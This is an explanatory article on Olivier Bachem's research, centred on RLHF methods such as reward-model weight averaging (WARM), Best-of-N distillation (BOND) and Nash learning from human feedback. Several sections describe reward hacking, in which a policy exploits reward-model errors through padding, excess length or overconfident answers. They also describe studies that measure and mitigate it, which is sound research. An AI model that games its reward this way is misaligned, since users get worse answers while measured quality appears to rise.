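# Olivier Bachem's work on reward-model averaging and learning from human preferences at Google DeepMind

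## Bachem's career and the problem of learned rewards

Olivier Bachem is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Since 2023 he has co-authored several papers on training language models from human preferences. In this training, people pick the better of two answers, and their choices steer the model towards answers like the ones they chose. The papers include WARM, which averages several models of human preference into one; BOND, which trains a language model to imitate the best of several of its own answers; *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which compares answers rather than scoring each one separately; and WARP, which averages trained language models.

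All four papers were written by teams. Alexandre Ramé is first author of WARM and WARP, Pier Giuseppe Sessa of BOND and Rémi Munos of the Nash paper. Bachem is listed last on BOND and WARP. Machine-learning teams often put a senior member in that position, but it doesn't show who had which idea. The difficulty common to all four papers is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Training therefore has to rely on a learned stand-in for human judgement, and its mistakes matter more the harder one trains against it.

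Google Research's profile *Olivier Bachem* gives a bachelor's degree in economics from St. Gallen, master's degrees in quantitative finance and in statistics, and a doctorate at ETH Zurich under the computer scientist Andreas Krause. The profile still lists him in the Google Brain team, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google DeepMind's family of freely downloadable language models, names him as a core contributor but doesn't give job titles. *RecurrentGemma* (2024), on an earlier related model, credits him in the group for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

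### Clustering, and two large experiments

His doctoral research was about clustering very large datasets. The standard problem, k-means, is to place k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre. A coreset is a small weighted sample for which this sum is close to its value on the full dataset, for any choice of centres, so one can cluster the sample instead.

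In *Scalable k-Means Clustering via Lightweight Coresets* (2018), Bachem, Mario Lucic and Krause built such a sample in two passes over the data. The first pass computes the mean. The second gives each point a sampling probability that is half uniform and half proportional to its squared distance from the mean. Outlying points, which can dominate the k-means objective, are therefore sampled more often, and each sampled point is weighted inversely to its probability to correct for this. In exchange for speed, the guarantee allows an extra error that grows with the overall spread of the data, whereas stricter coresets allow only a percentage error.

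Related work dealt with seeding, the choice of starting centres. The usual method, k-means++, draws each new centre with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the centres already chosen, which requires a full pass over the data for every centre. In 2016, Bachem and colleagues replaced the exact draw with an approximation that uses a short random walk over data points. His entry in the dblp computer-science bibliography, *Olivier Bachem*, lists this work from 2015 to 2018, when his subjects change.

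One of the new subjects was representation learning. A photograph of an object depends on a few underlying factors such as shape, position and lighting. A disentangled representation would give each factor its own coordinate, and by 2018 several groups had proposed methods for learning one from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, with Bachem as last author, proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that such learning is impossible without inductive biases, meaning assumptions built into the model and the data. The paper won a best-paper award at ICML 2019, one of the field's main conferences.

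A case with two factors shows why. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same curve, but each mixes both factors. A generator built on the rotated coordinates can produce the same images, equally often, as one built on the originals, so no number of unlabelled images is enough to tell the two generators apart. The theorem extends this to other distributions of independent factors, using transformations more complex than a rotation.

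The impossibility proof does not rule out methods that happen to make the right assumptions, so the team also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven datasets, with many settings and random seeds for each. The methods enforced the properties that their training losses encouraged, but the team found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Greater disentanglement also did not appear to reduce the number of examples that a later task needed, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting it. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that disentanglement metrics do not always measure the same thing. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*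 (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) condensed the theorem and the experiments into a short guide for practitioners to the limits of existing methods.

The second big experiment concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from what its current version does. Implementing these seemingly simple algorithms involves dozens of decisions that papers barely discuss, so it is hard to know whether a new algorithm performed better because of its idea or its code. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) put more than 50 of these decisions into one framework and trained over 250,000 agents in five simulated control environments. They varied related decisions together and held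 the others at sensible values.

The agent's behaviour before any training had a surprisingly large effect on the results. The team recommended making the initial weights of the policy's last layer about a hundred times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the agent observes. They also recommended always normalising the observations and using the loss from PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the agent. In all five environments, simulated bodies learned to move, so the advice may not carry over to language models.

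Bachem also worked on image generation, simulation and imitation learning in these years. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) replaced the single score for an image generator with two, one for how realistic its samples are and one for how much of the variety in real images they cover. *Google Research Football* (2020) introduced a simulated football game for training reinforcement learning agents. *Brax* (2021) introduced a physics engine for simulating rigid bodies at large scale. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) applied the on-policy study's approach to agents that learn by copying demonstrations. It trained more than 500,000 agents and used both synthetic and human demonstrations.

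### From preferences to a reward

In a simulated walking task, the reward can be something easy to compute, such as the distance covered. A summary or a piece of advice has no such built-in number, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to predict a reward from people's choices. The usual form of RLHF has four steps.

Developers first take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting SFT model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x.

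Developers next collect preference pairs, for which the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person says which is better. They ask for comparisons because people find it hard to grade answers on a consistent scale, and one rater may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five.

The third step turns the pairs into scores. A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). To train it, one needs a link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write y⁺ for the answer that the rater chose and y⁻ for the other. Then

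P(rater chooses y⁺) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.13; if it puts it 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13. So the model pays heavily for confident mistakes and has little left to gain on pairs it already ranks well. Only differences enter the formula, which means that a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that each answer has one fixed score that accounts for every comparison it takes part in. People whose preferences run in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, break that assumption, and Nash learning drops it.

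In the last step the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor).

The anchor is a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_anchor(y|x) ) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the anchor. β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

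### Reward hacking and the price of the KL penalty

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Suppose the better answers in the preference pairs were often longer because they held more information. A reward model can then reduce its loss by giving higher scores for length itself, which does little harm on the pairs it was trained on. But reinforcement learning changes the answers by shifting the policy towards whatever scores well, including padding, so they fill up with repetition and needless caveats. In this failure, called reward hacking, the measured reward rises while the answers get no better, or get worse.

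How much the penalty helps can be worked out exactly, because the best policy for the objective above has a known form:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_anchor(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

The anchor's probabilities are multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, and it grows faster when β is small. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one concise and one padded. The anchor gives the concise answer 90% of the time and the padded one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the concise answer 1 and the padded answer 3.

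| β | Share of padded answers | Average reward | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 2.72 | 1.58 |

With β at 4, the policy hardly moves and the flaw in the reward model does little damage. With β at 0.5, the policy mostly produces padded answers. The table would be the same if the second answer were a correct one that the anchor rarely found and that deserved its 3 points, so the setting that held back the padding would also have held back the improvement. The penalty depends on how unusual an answer is for the anchor, not on whether its score is deserved. For the same reason, it is weak against faults that are already fairly common in the anchor's answers, since making them more frequent adds little divergence. Tuning β therefore changes the balance between safety and gain but doesn't correct the reward model's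 errors, which WARM tries to reduce directly.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2022), from Bachem's earlier reinforcement-learning work with Shideh Rezaeifar and colleagues, addresses a related problem in agents that must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. The researchers train a network to reconstruct the data and subtract its prediction error from the reward, so that an action unlike anything in the dataset loses value. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, this penalty keeps the policy where there is evidence, but it measures departure from recorded data rather than from another model's behavior.

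### An entailment model and a crowd of listeners

Rewards need not come from human preferences. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues, including Bachem, wanted to stop summarising models from stating things that the source article does not support. They took their reward from a textual-entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The more clearly the policy's summary follows from the article, the higher the reward. This method doesn't require human-written summaries for comparison, or people to rate pairs of summaries to train the scorer.

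The method considerably improved the summaries' faithfulness to the source, according to both automatic measures and human evaluation. Salience and conciseness also improved, although the reward did not measure them. The authors also checked for side effects, because greater consistency can make summaries less informative or more extractive, with wording copied from the article. A copied sentence follows from the article, and so does a summary so vague that it could hardly be false, so even a perfect entailment model would give both the highest score. A more accurate scorer would not fix this weakness, because it lies in what the reward measures. Keeping the policy close to an SFT summariser helps, since that model has learned from examples to write summaries with some content.

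Music has no such test. MusicLM is a Google model that generates music from a written description. Given a request for energetic exercise music, it might produce a guitar solo or a techno track, and neither would be wrong. In *MusicRL* (2024), Geoffrey Cideron and colleagues, including Bachem, fine-tuned MusicLM by reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. For the first, they designed scores for audio quality and for how well the music fits the description, with help from selected raters. For the second, they released MusicLM to the public, collected 300,000 pairwise preferences from its users, and trained a reward model on them, as in RLHF.

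Human raters preferred both resulting models to the original MusicLM, and their favourite was a third model that combined the two rewards. The evaluations show that people enjoyed the output more, which is the right test for music, but they rely on the same kind of judgement that supplied the training signal. The researchers then examined what drove the preferences and found that audio quality and fit to the description explained only part of them. Training on the 300,000 choices let the reward capture some of the other qualities listeners responded to, without anyone having to name them.

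That breadth makes a preference reward harder to check than an entailment score. To test whether the entailment reward encourages copying, a researcher can measure how much of each summary comes word for word from the article. With a reward learned from listeners, it is not obvious what to measure, because the reward model may reflect partly their taste and partly the chance selection of clips they compared.

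## WARM: averaging reward models to reduce reward hacking

Some of a reward model's errors come from chance, such as the order of the training pairs. Training it again on the same pairs gives a model with partly different errors, and averaging the two should cancel some of them. In *WARM* (Weight Averaged Reward Models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) used this idea to defend against reward hacking. They trained up to ten reward models and averaged their parameters, or weights, into one model.

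### Two causes of reward hacking

Ramé and colleagues trace reward hacking to distribution shift and inconsistent preferences. Distribution shift means the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones it learned from, because its training pairs often come from other language models and the policy's answers keep changing during reinforcement learning. Reward models can also give more extreme scores to unfamiliar answers, which can draw the policy further from the training data.

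Inconsistent preferences are a flaw in the training data. Raters get tired, misunderstand the task or disagree, and some judge answers by easy cues such as length, bullet points or politeness. When OpenAI collected preferences for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, its raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A reward model can memorise the inconsistent labels, but this doesn't help it score new answers.

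### Averaging scores and averaging weights

Researchers had already combined reward models by prediction ensembling, which means running several models and averaging their scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, in an early paper on learning rewards from human preferences. Thomas Coste and colleagues showed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles can reduce reward hacking, though a plain average helped less than cautious rules such as taking the lowest score. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members often made the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from pre-training onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

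An ensemble of ten reward models also needs about ten times the memory and computation of a single model to score each answer. WARM requires just as many training runs but leaves only one model to use.

Developers start from an SFT model and attach a final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. They train this layer alone at first, so that later training disturbs the rest of the model less. They then fine-tune M copies on the same preference pairs, each with the pairs in a different order and with slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. The copies can also start from checkpoints saved at different points during SFT, a variant that the authors named Baklava after the diamond shape of its diagram. The last step is to take the mean:

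φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M,

where φᵢ is the full list of weights from run i.

Averaging weights generally fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. A network's output doesn't depend on the order of its internal units, so two networks can do the same job with their units arranged differently. If unit 1 detects politeness in one network and length in the other, a unit with the averaged weights may detect neither. Shared pre-training keeps the fine-tuned models close enough together for averaging to work.

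The property that makes it work is linear mode connectivity. For two models φ₁ and φ₂ and every λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy( (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ) · accuracy(φ₁) + λ · accuracy(φ₂).

If two reward models rank 76% and 74% of the test pairs correctly, the model made by averaging their weights gets at least 75% right. Experiments support this pattern, but it is not a theorem. Ramé and colleagues confirmed it for reward models trained on summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Averaging helps only if the training runs differ. When the team averaged checkpoints from a single run, the results were too weak to be worth using.

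### Why averaging weights might filter out noise

When two sets of weights lie close together, the score changes almost linearly between them, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the scores, with less compute. But when the team swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced the wrong labels less often than the ensemble did. It was also slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs, equal or better on held-out pairs of the same kind, and better on summaries from other language models. These results are consistent with the weight average memorising less than the ensemble.

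To explain it, the authors analyse a simplified reward model with two parts. One part extracts features from an answer, and the other decides how much each feature counts. A training run either learns a given feature in both parts or misses it in both. Let f be 1 if the run learns the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that f is 1. The feature's contribution to the score is then proportional to f × f, with one factor from each part. Over a large number of runs,

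ensembling gives: average of (f × f) = average of f = p

weight averaging gives: (average of f) × (average of f) = p²

Ensembling multiplies within each run and then averages the results, so squaring changes nothing, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. Weight averaging instead averages each part across runs before multiplying.

Suppose that a run learns a real sign of quality with p = 0.9 and a quirk of some mislabelled pairs with p = 0.2. An ensemble gives the real sign 4.5 times the weight of the quirk. Weight averaging gives it about 20 times the weight (0.81 against 0.04). That figure is for an unlimited number of runs. With M independent runs the expected weight is p² + p(1 − p)/M, so a small average gets only part of the benefit:

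| Probability that a run learns the feature | Ensembling | Weight averaging, M = 2 | Weight averaging, M = 10 | Weight averaging, unlimited M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.04 |
| Ratio of 0.9 row to 0.2 row | 4.5 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 20.3 |

The derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions: features don't overlap, each is wholly present or absent in a run, the inputs contain very little noise, and training data are unlimited. The squaring comes from having two layers. With L layers of the same kind, the weight would be p to the power L, as the authors point out, and in a 50-layer network even a feature with p = 0.9 would keep only about half a percent of its weight. Real reward models evidently don't behave like that, so the argument gives a reason to expect some filtering but doesn't show how much.

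The share of runs that learn a feature is also an imperfect guide to whether the feature is good. Only one run in five might learn a subtle sign of quality, such as whether a summary gets a date right, and weight averaging would suppress it along with the noise. But a shortcut that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, as the first row of the table shows. The WARM paper acknowledges that if every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM will probably do the same.

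### The summarisation experiments

The main experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, supplied the preference labels by comparing pairs of summaries. The team trained ten reward models from the much smaller PaLM-XXS and used them to train policies based on PaLM-XS. Ramé's slides on *WARM* give the sizes as 340 billion parameters for PaLM-L, 1 billion for PaLM-XXS and 8 billion for PaLM-XS.

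The team tracked reward hacking with a separate, larger reward model not used in training. With a single PaLM-XXS reward model, this control reward rose at first and then collapsed during training. WARM reached a higher peak and held it for longer, both with the original labels and with 25% of them swapped. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six but didn't raise the peak. The team suggests this may be because the last four models were individually less accurate. WARM also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did, so the policy could move further from its anchor before reward model errors outweighed the gains.

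The team plotted the control reward against KL divergence and repeated the runs at three penalty strengths, and WARM kept its advantage. A comparison at one strength could have misled, because if averaging merely shrank the differences between scores, it would delay the collapse in the same way as a stronger KL penalty.

PaLM-L also judged the finished policies, and preferred summaries from a policy trained with six averaged reward models to those of the SFT model 99.8% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward model already reached 98.5%, according to Ramé's slides, so a direct comparison is more useful. The WARM policy won 79.4% of the time against a policy trained on the best single reward model. WARM also helped without reinforcement learning. When the team used it to pick the best of up to 1,000 summaries from a fixed model, the selected summary beat a random one up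 to 92.5% of the time.

The 79.4% result shows that six averaged models gave a better training signal than one, but not that averaging weights is better than averaging scores. To limit computation, the team ran reinforcement learning with an ensemble only at M = 2. That ensemble did worse than two weight-averaged models, which favours WARM, but an ensemble of six or ten might have done much better. The comparison matters less for a developer who doesn't have the resources to run an ensemble that large.

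The result is also limited because PaLM-L both supplied the training labels and judged which policy won, so any bias in its judgements counts as quality at both stages. The setup can still show whether a policy exploited the small reward model at the expense of the preferences it was meant to learn, but not whether people would like the summaries. Earlier work had found, however, that labels made this way agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. The reinforcement learning experiments also cover only one task, with short outputs.

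The accuracy figures are less striking. In the tests that averaged two models trained on clean labels, the individual models, their ensemble and their weight average scored within one percentage point of each other on summaries from other language models. The team had also ranked the ten runs by accuracy on the same test set before choosing which to average, which slightly inflates the reported accuracy. A small gain in accuracy could still matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the policy toward cases that the reward model gets wrong. But accuracy did not reliably predict usefulness even within the paper. In one of the selection tests, the second most accurate reward model picked better summaries than the most accurate one.

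### Tests by other researchers

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested WARM on general instructions instead of summaries. They averaged five reward models trained with different learning rates and random seeds, and used the averaged model to train the small Gemma2-2B model with PPO. They judged the results with DeepSeek-V3, which had not labelled the training data, and used a length-controlled win rate to correct for such judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

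| Training method | Length-controlled win rate against the SFT model | Score on MT-Bench, a conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| PPO with one reward model | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| PPO with WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| PPO with rewards rescaled by their running range | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PPO with PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

WARM succeeded in a new setting where ordinary PPO ruined the model and four other remedies did no better, but two methods that need only one reward model beat it. One of these, PAR, is the team's own method. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through the logistic function, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards destabilise the critic, a network that PPO uses to predict future reward. If so, part of the collapse came from the size of the scores and would have happened even if the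 reward model had ranked every answer correctly. Limiting the scores fixes that more directly than averaging does, and a developer could do both.

This comparison did not include a prediction ensemble, so it did not test the p² argument. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did compare averaging reward models' scores with averaging their weights. They ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model, and then combined the reward models from all rounds. The two methods performed about the same except at moderate distances from the anchor, and neither clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. Training one reward model on the pooled preferences from every round worked best.

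That is little evidence that averaging weights has a special benefit, but the test differs from WARM in important ways. Each reward model had learned from a different policy's answers and had only 70 or 160 million parameters. The final layer of each model also started from random weights. According to Ramé's slides, weight averaging matches or beats ensembling except when developers skip the separate training of that layer.

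Another objection is that averaging can't correct an error shared by all the runs. If a reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the SFT model's answers, which may be a poor one for the answers that the policy writes later. More runs don't help, because training moves them all toward the same approximation and averaging only reduces the variation around it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue on these grounds that ensembles and WARM make the reward model more accurate but don't deal with distribution shift directly.

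Ackermann and colleagues address this by retraining the reward model on the same pairs during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to answers the current policy is likely to write. On TL;DR, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Some of the gain came from moving the anchor to the current policy at each stage, which is also part of the method. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. They didn't compare their method with WARM, but they suggest the two could work together.

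### Errors that every reward model shares

Linear mode connectivity requires a common pre-trained model, which is a source of shared error. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers had reward models score every item in their vocabulary as a possible reply to a prompt, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring items. Reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma showed systematically different values. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. In WARM, a bias of this kind would probably appear in every run, so p would be close to 1. An ensemble can mix models with different pre-training. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and the results in *Helping or Herding?* suggest it is worth having.

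A developer who knows about a shared bias can try to correct it directly, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The paper attributes these changes to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models' tendency to favour answers that sound confident.

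Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere, because the same reward model can lead to either outcome, depending on the anchor. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward model and then measuring several features of the results, including length, confidence and flattery. Their theorem is about corrections aimed at a single feature, which WARM doesn't attempt, but it is a good reason not to judge any reward model by its accuracy alone. For WARM, the benchmark results from Fu and colleagues cover only one of these features, length. Answers were about a fifth longer than the SFT model's with WARM and about a third longer with PAR.

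In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to weaken shared shortcuts without listing them. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, and use the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model. Padding and flattery could accompany an answer to almost any prompt, so they should help little with reconstruction. The decoder favoured the original answer over a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it was close to chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it can only supplement human preferences. Adding the error signal raised a Gemma reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.2% to 86.8%. When they used their reward models to choose among several answers, the chosen answers were shorter and had higher length-controlled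 win rates.

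## BOND and Nash learning: training on comparisons between answers

In the tests by Fu and colleagues, limiting the size of the reward was the best defence against reward hacking. BOND and Nash learning go further and ignore its size. BOND uses a reward model only to rank answers. Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and gives the probability that people prefer the first.

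### The Best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without further training by drawing N answers to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the best one. This raises reward a lot with little KL divergence from the original model, but each reply takes about N times as much compute to produce. In *BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to produce the same distribution of answers as Best-of-N while drawing only one answer per prompt.

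That requires a formula for the distribution. Let q(y) be an answer's quantile, the share of the anchor's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare enough to ignore, as with continuous rewards, then

π_BoN(y|x) = π_anchor(y|x) · N · q(y)^(N−1).

An answer at quantile q of the anchor's scores wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability q^(N−1). It could have been any of the N draws, so best-of-N sampling makes it N × q^(N−1) times as likely as under the anchor. For N = 4, an answer at the 0.9 quantile becomes 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely. No answer can become more than four times as likely. The KL divergence from the anchor is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for N = 4.

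The formula has the same form as the best policy in ordinary RLHF, π_anchor · exp(r/β). Setting r = log q and β = 1/(N − 1) turns the exponential into q^(N−1). Best-of-N therefore solves an RLHF problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the quantile and a larger N means a weaker KL penalty. The logarithm is steepest at low quantiles, so a policy gains more by avoiding bad answers than by perfecting good ones. Moving from the 0.1 to the 0.2 quantile adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11.

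### From Best-of-N to J-BOND

To estimate q for an answer, the team drew 16 answers to the same prompt from the anchor and counted how many scored no higher than it. They also had to choose how to measure the distance between the policy and its target, because KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Minimising KL(π_BoN ‖ π) amounts to imitating Best-of-N answers. The policy is penalised for missing any kind of answer that Best-of-N gives, so it may spread too widely. Minimising KL(π ‖ π_BoN) amounts to reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward, which penalises answers that Best-of-N rarely gives and may leave the policy producing only a few kinds of answer. The Jeffreys divergence is a weighted average of the two.

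The team tested this on XSum, a dataset of news articles to summarise, with N = 4, 8 and 16. The policy was a T5 language model, and an entailment model provided the reward. With equal weights, training reduced both divergences and raised the quantiles about as much as reinforcement learning alone did, and more than imitation alone did.

A large N magnifies small errors in q, since they grow with the exponent. Mistaking a quantile of 0.9 for 0.95 inflates an answer's probability by 18% at N = 4 but about 30-fold at N = 64. To avoid this, Sessa and colleagues train the policy towards Best-of-2 of the anchor, replace the anchor with the trained policy and repeat. The best of two answers that are each the best of two is the best of four, so six perfect rounds would give Best-of-64. On XSum, where the anchor moved every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising after the runs with a fixed N had levelled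 off, with about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

J-BOND is the version of BOND for larger models, and it takes less compute. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers. The policy's own answer gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which equals log 0.5 as the theory requires. An answer at the 0.9 quantile averages −0.03, close to the maximum of 0. This reward therefore discourages poor answers but hardly distinguishes among good ones.

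The anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's at every step, an idea WARP also uses. Moving them 2% per step gave the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with a much lower KL divergence from the original model.

The team then trained Gemma 7B for conversation with J-BOND and with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using four penalty strengths for REINFORCE. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than any of the four REINFORCE runs. For the table, the team used each method's best checkpoints. Gemini, Google's larger model, scored their answers against those of three Mistral models, from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

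| Test | Standard RLHF | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| Score against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Score against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The paper calls these gains consistent and significant. They are consistent, but in conversation, which the training was meant to improve, they are at most 0.03 on a three-point scale. The large gains are in mathematics and science, though the 26.6% on GPQA is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

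Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, developed nearly the same method at the same time, using only KL(π ‖ π_BoN) and a fixed N. In their summarisation and controlled-generation experiments, Best-of-N itself worked best, and the model they trained to imitate it came closest, ahead of standard RLHF. This supports Best-of-N as a training target, independently of J-BOND's details. Sessa and colleagues found that J-BOND had a better trade-off than the variational method on Gemma 7B, but they had replaced the variational method's careful quantile estimates with J-BOND's two-answer shortcut.

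### What ranks protect against

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is more robust to reward hacking, because it depends only on ranks and mostly discourages bad answers. Their experiments don't test this directly. The curves of reward against KL divergence use the same reward model that trained the policy, so a policy that exploited that model's errors would still score well. The WARM experiments used a separate control reward to detect this problem.

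In the earlier example of a concise and a padded answer, the anchor gives the padded answer 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it higher. Best-of-N therefore returns the padded answer whenever it appears at least once in N draws.

| Method | Share of padded answers if it scores 2 points higher | If it scores 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with β = 1 | 45% | over 99.9% |
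| Best-of-4 | 34% | 34% |
| Best-of-16 | 81% | 81% |
| Best-of-64 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Using ranks makes the size of a reward model's error irrelevant, which protects against extreme scores if reward models give them to unfamiliar answers. But ranking doesn't correct the error when the reward model wrongly puts an answer first, and each round of iterative BOND doubles the effective N. J-BOND's optional extra KL penalty doesn't stop the policy from drifting away from the original model, because it ties the policy to the moving anchor, so a developer still has to decide when to stop training.

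### Preferences that run in a circle

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that answers can be ranked, because a group's preferences can fail to fit any ranking even when each member's do. Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

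A Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives A, B and C the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison when the true rate is 67%. If A beat B slightly more often, say 70% of the time, A would get the highest score. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty would then nearly always answer A, although people prefer C to A two times out of three.

A preference model can represent the whole circle. Munos and colleagues then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write an answer and the preferred answer wins. For the circle, it is the equal mixture:

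| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Always B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Always C | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If A beats B 70% of the time, the equilibrium shifts only a little, to about 31% A, 31% B and 38% C.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a solution fits the diversity of human preferences better than always giving one answer. That is true when preferences form a circle, but if there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to always answer A. Even in the circle, the average person does no better with the mixture. Always answering A gives one person their favourite, one their second choice and one their last, while the mixture gives everybody an equal chance of each. The mixture is fairer, and no rival can win a majority against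 it. But it is less consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the equilibrium has to be random whenever no single answer is preferred by a majority to each of the others, so two people with the same question may get different answers.

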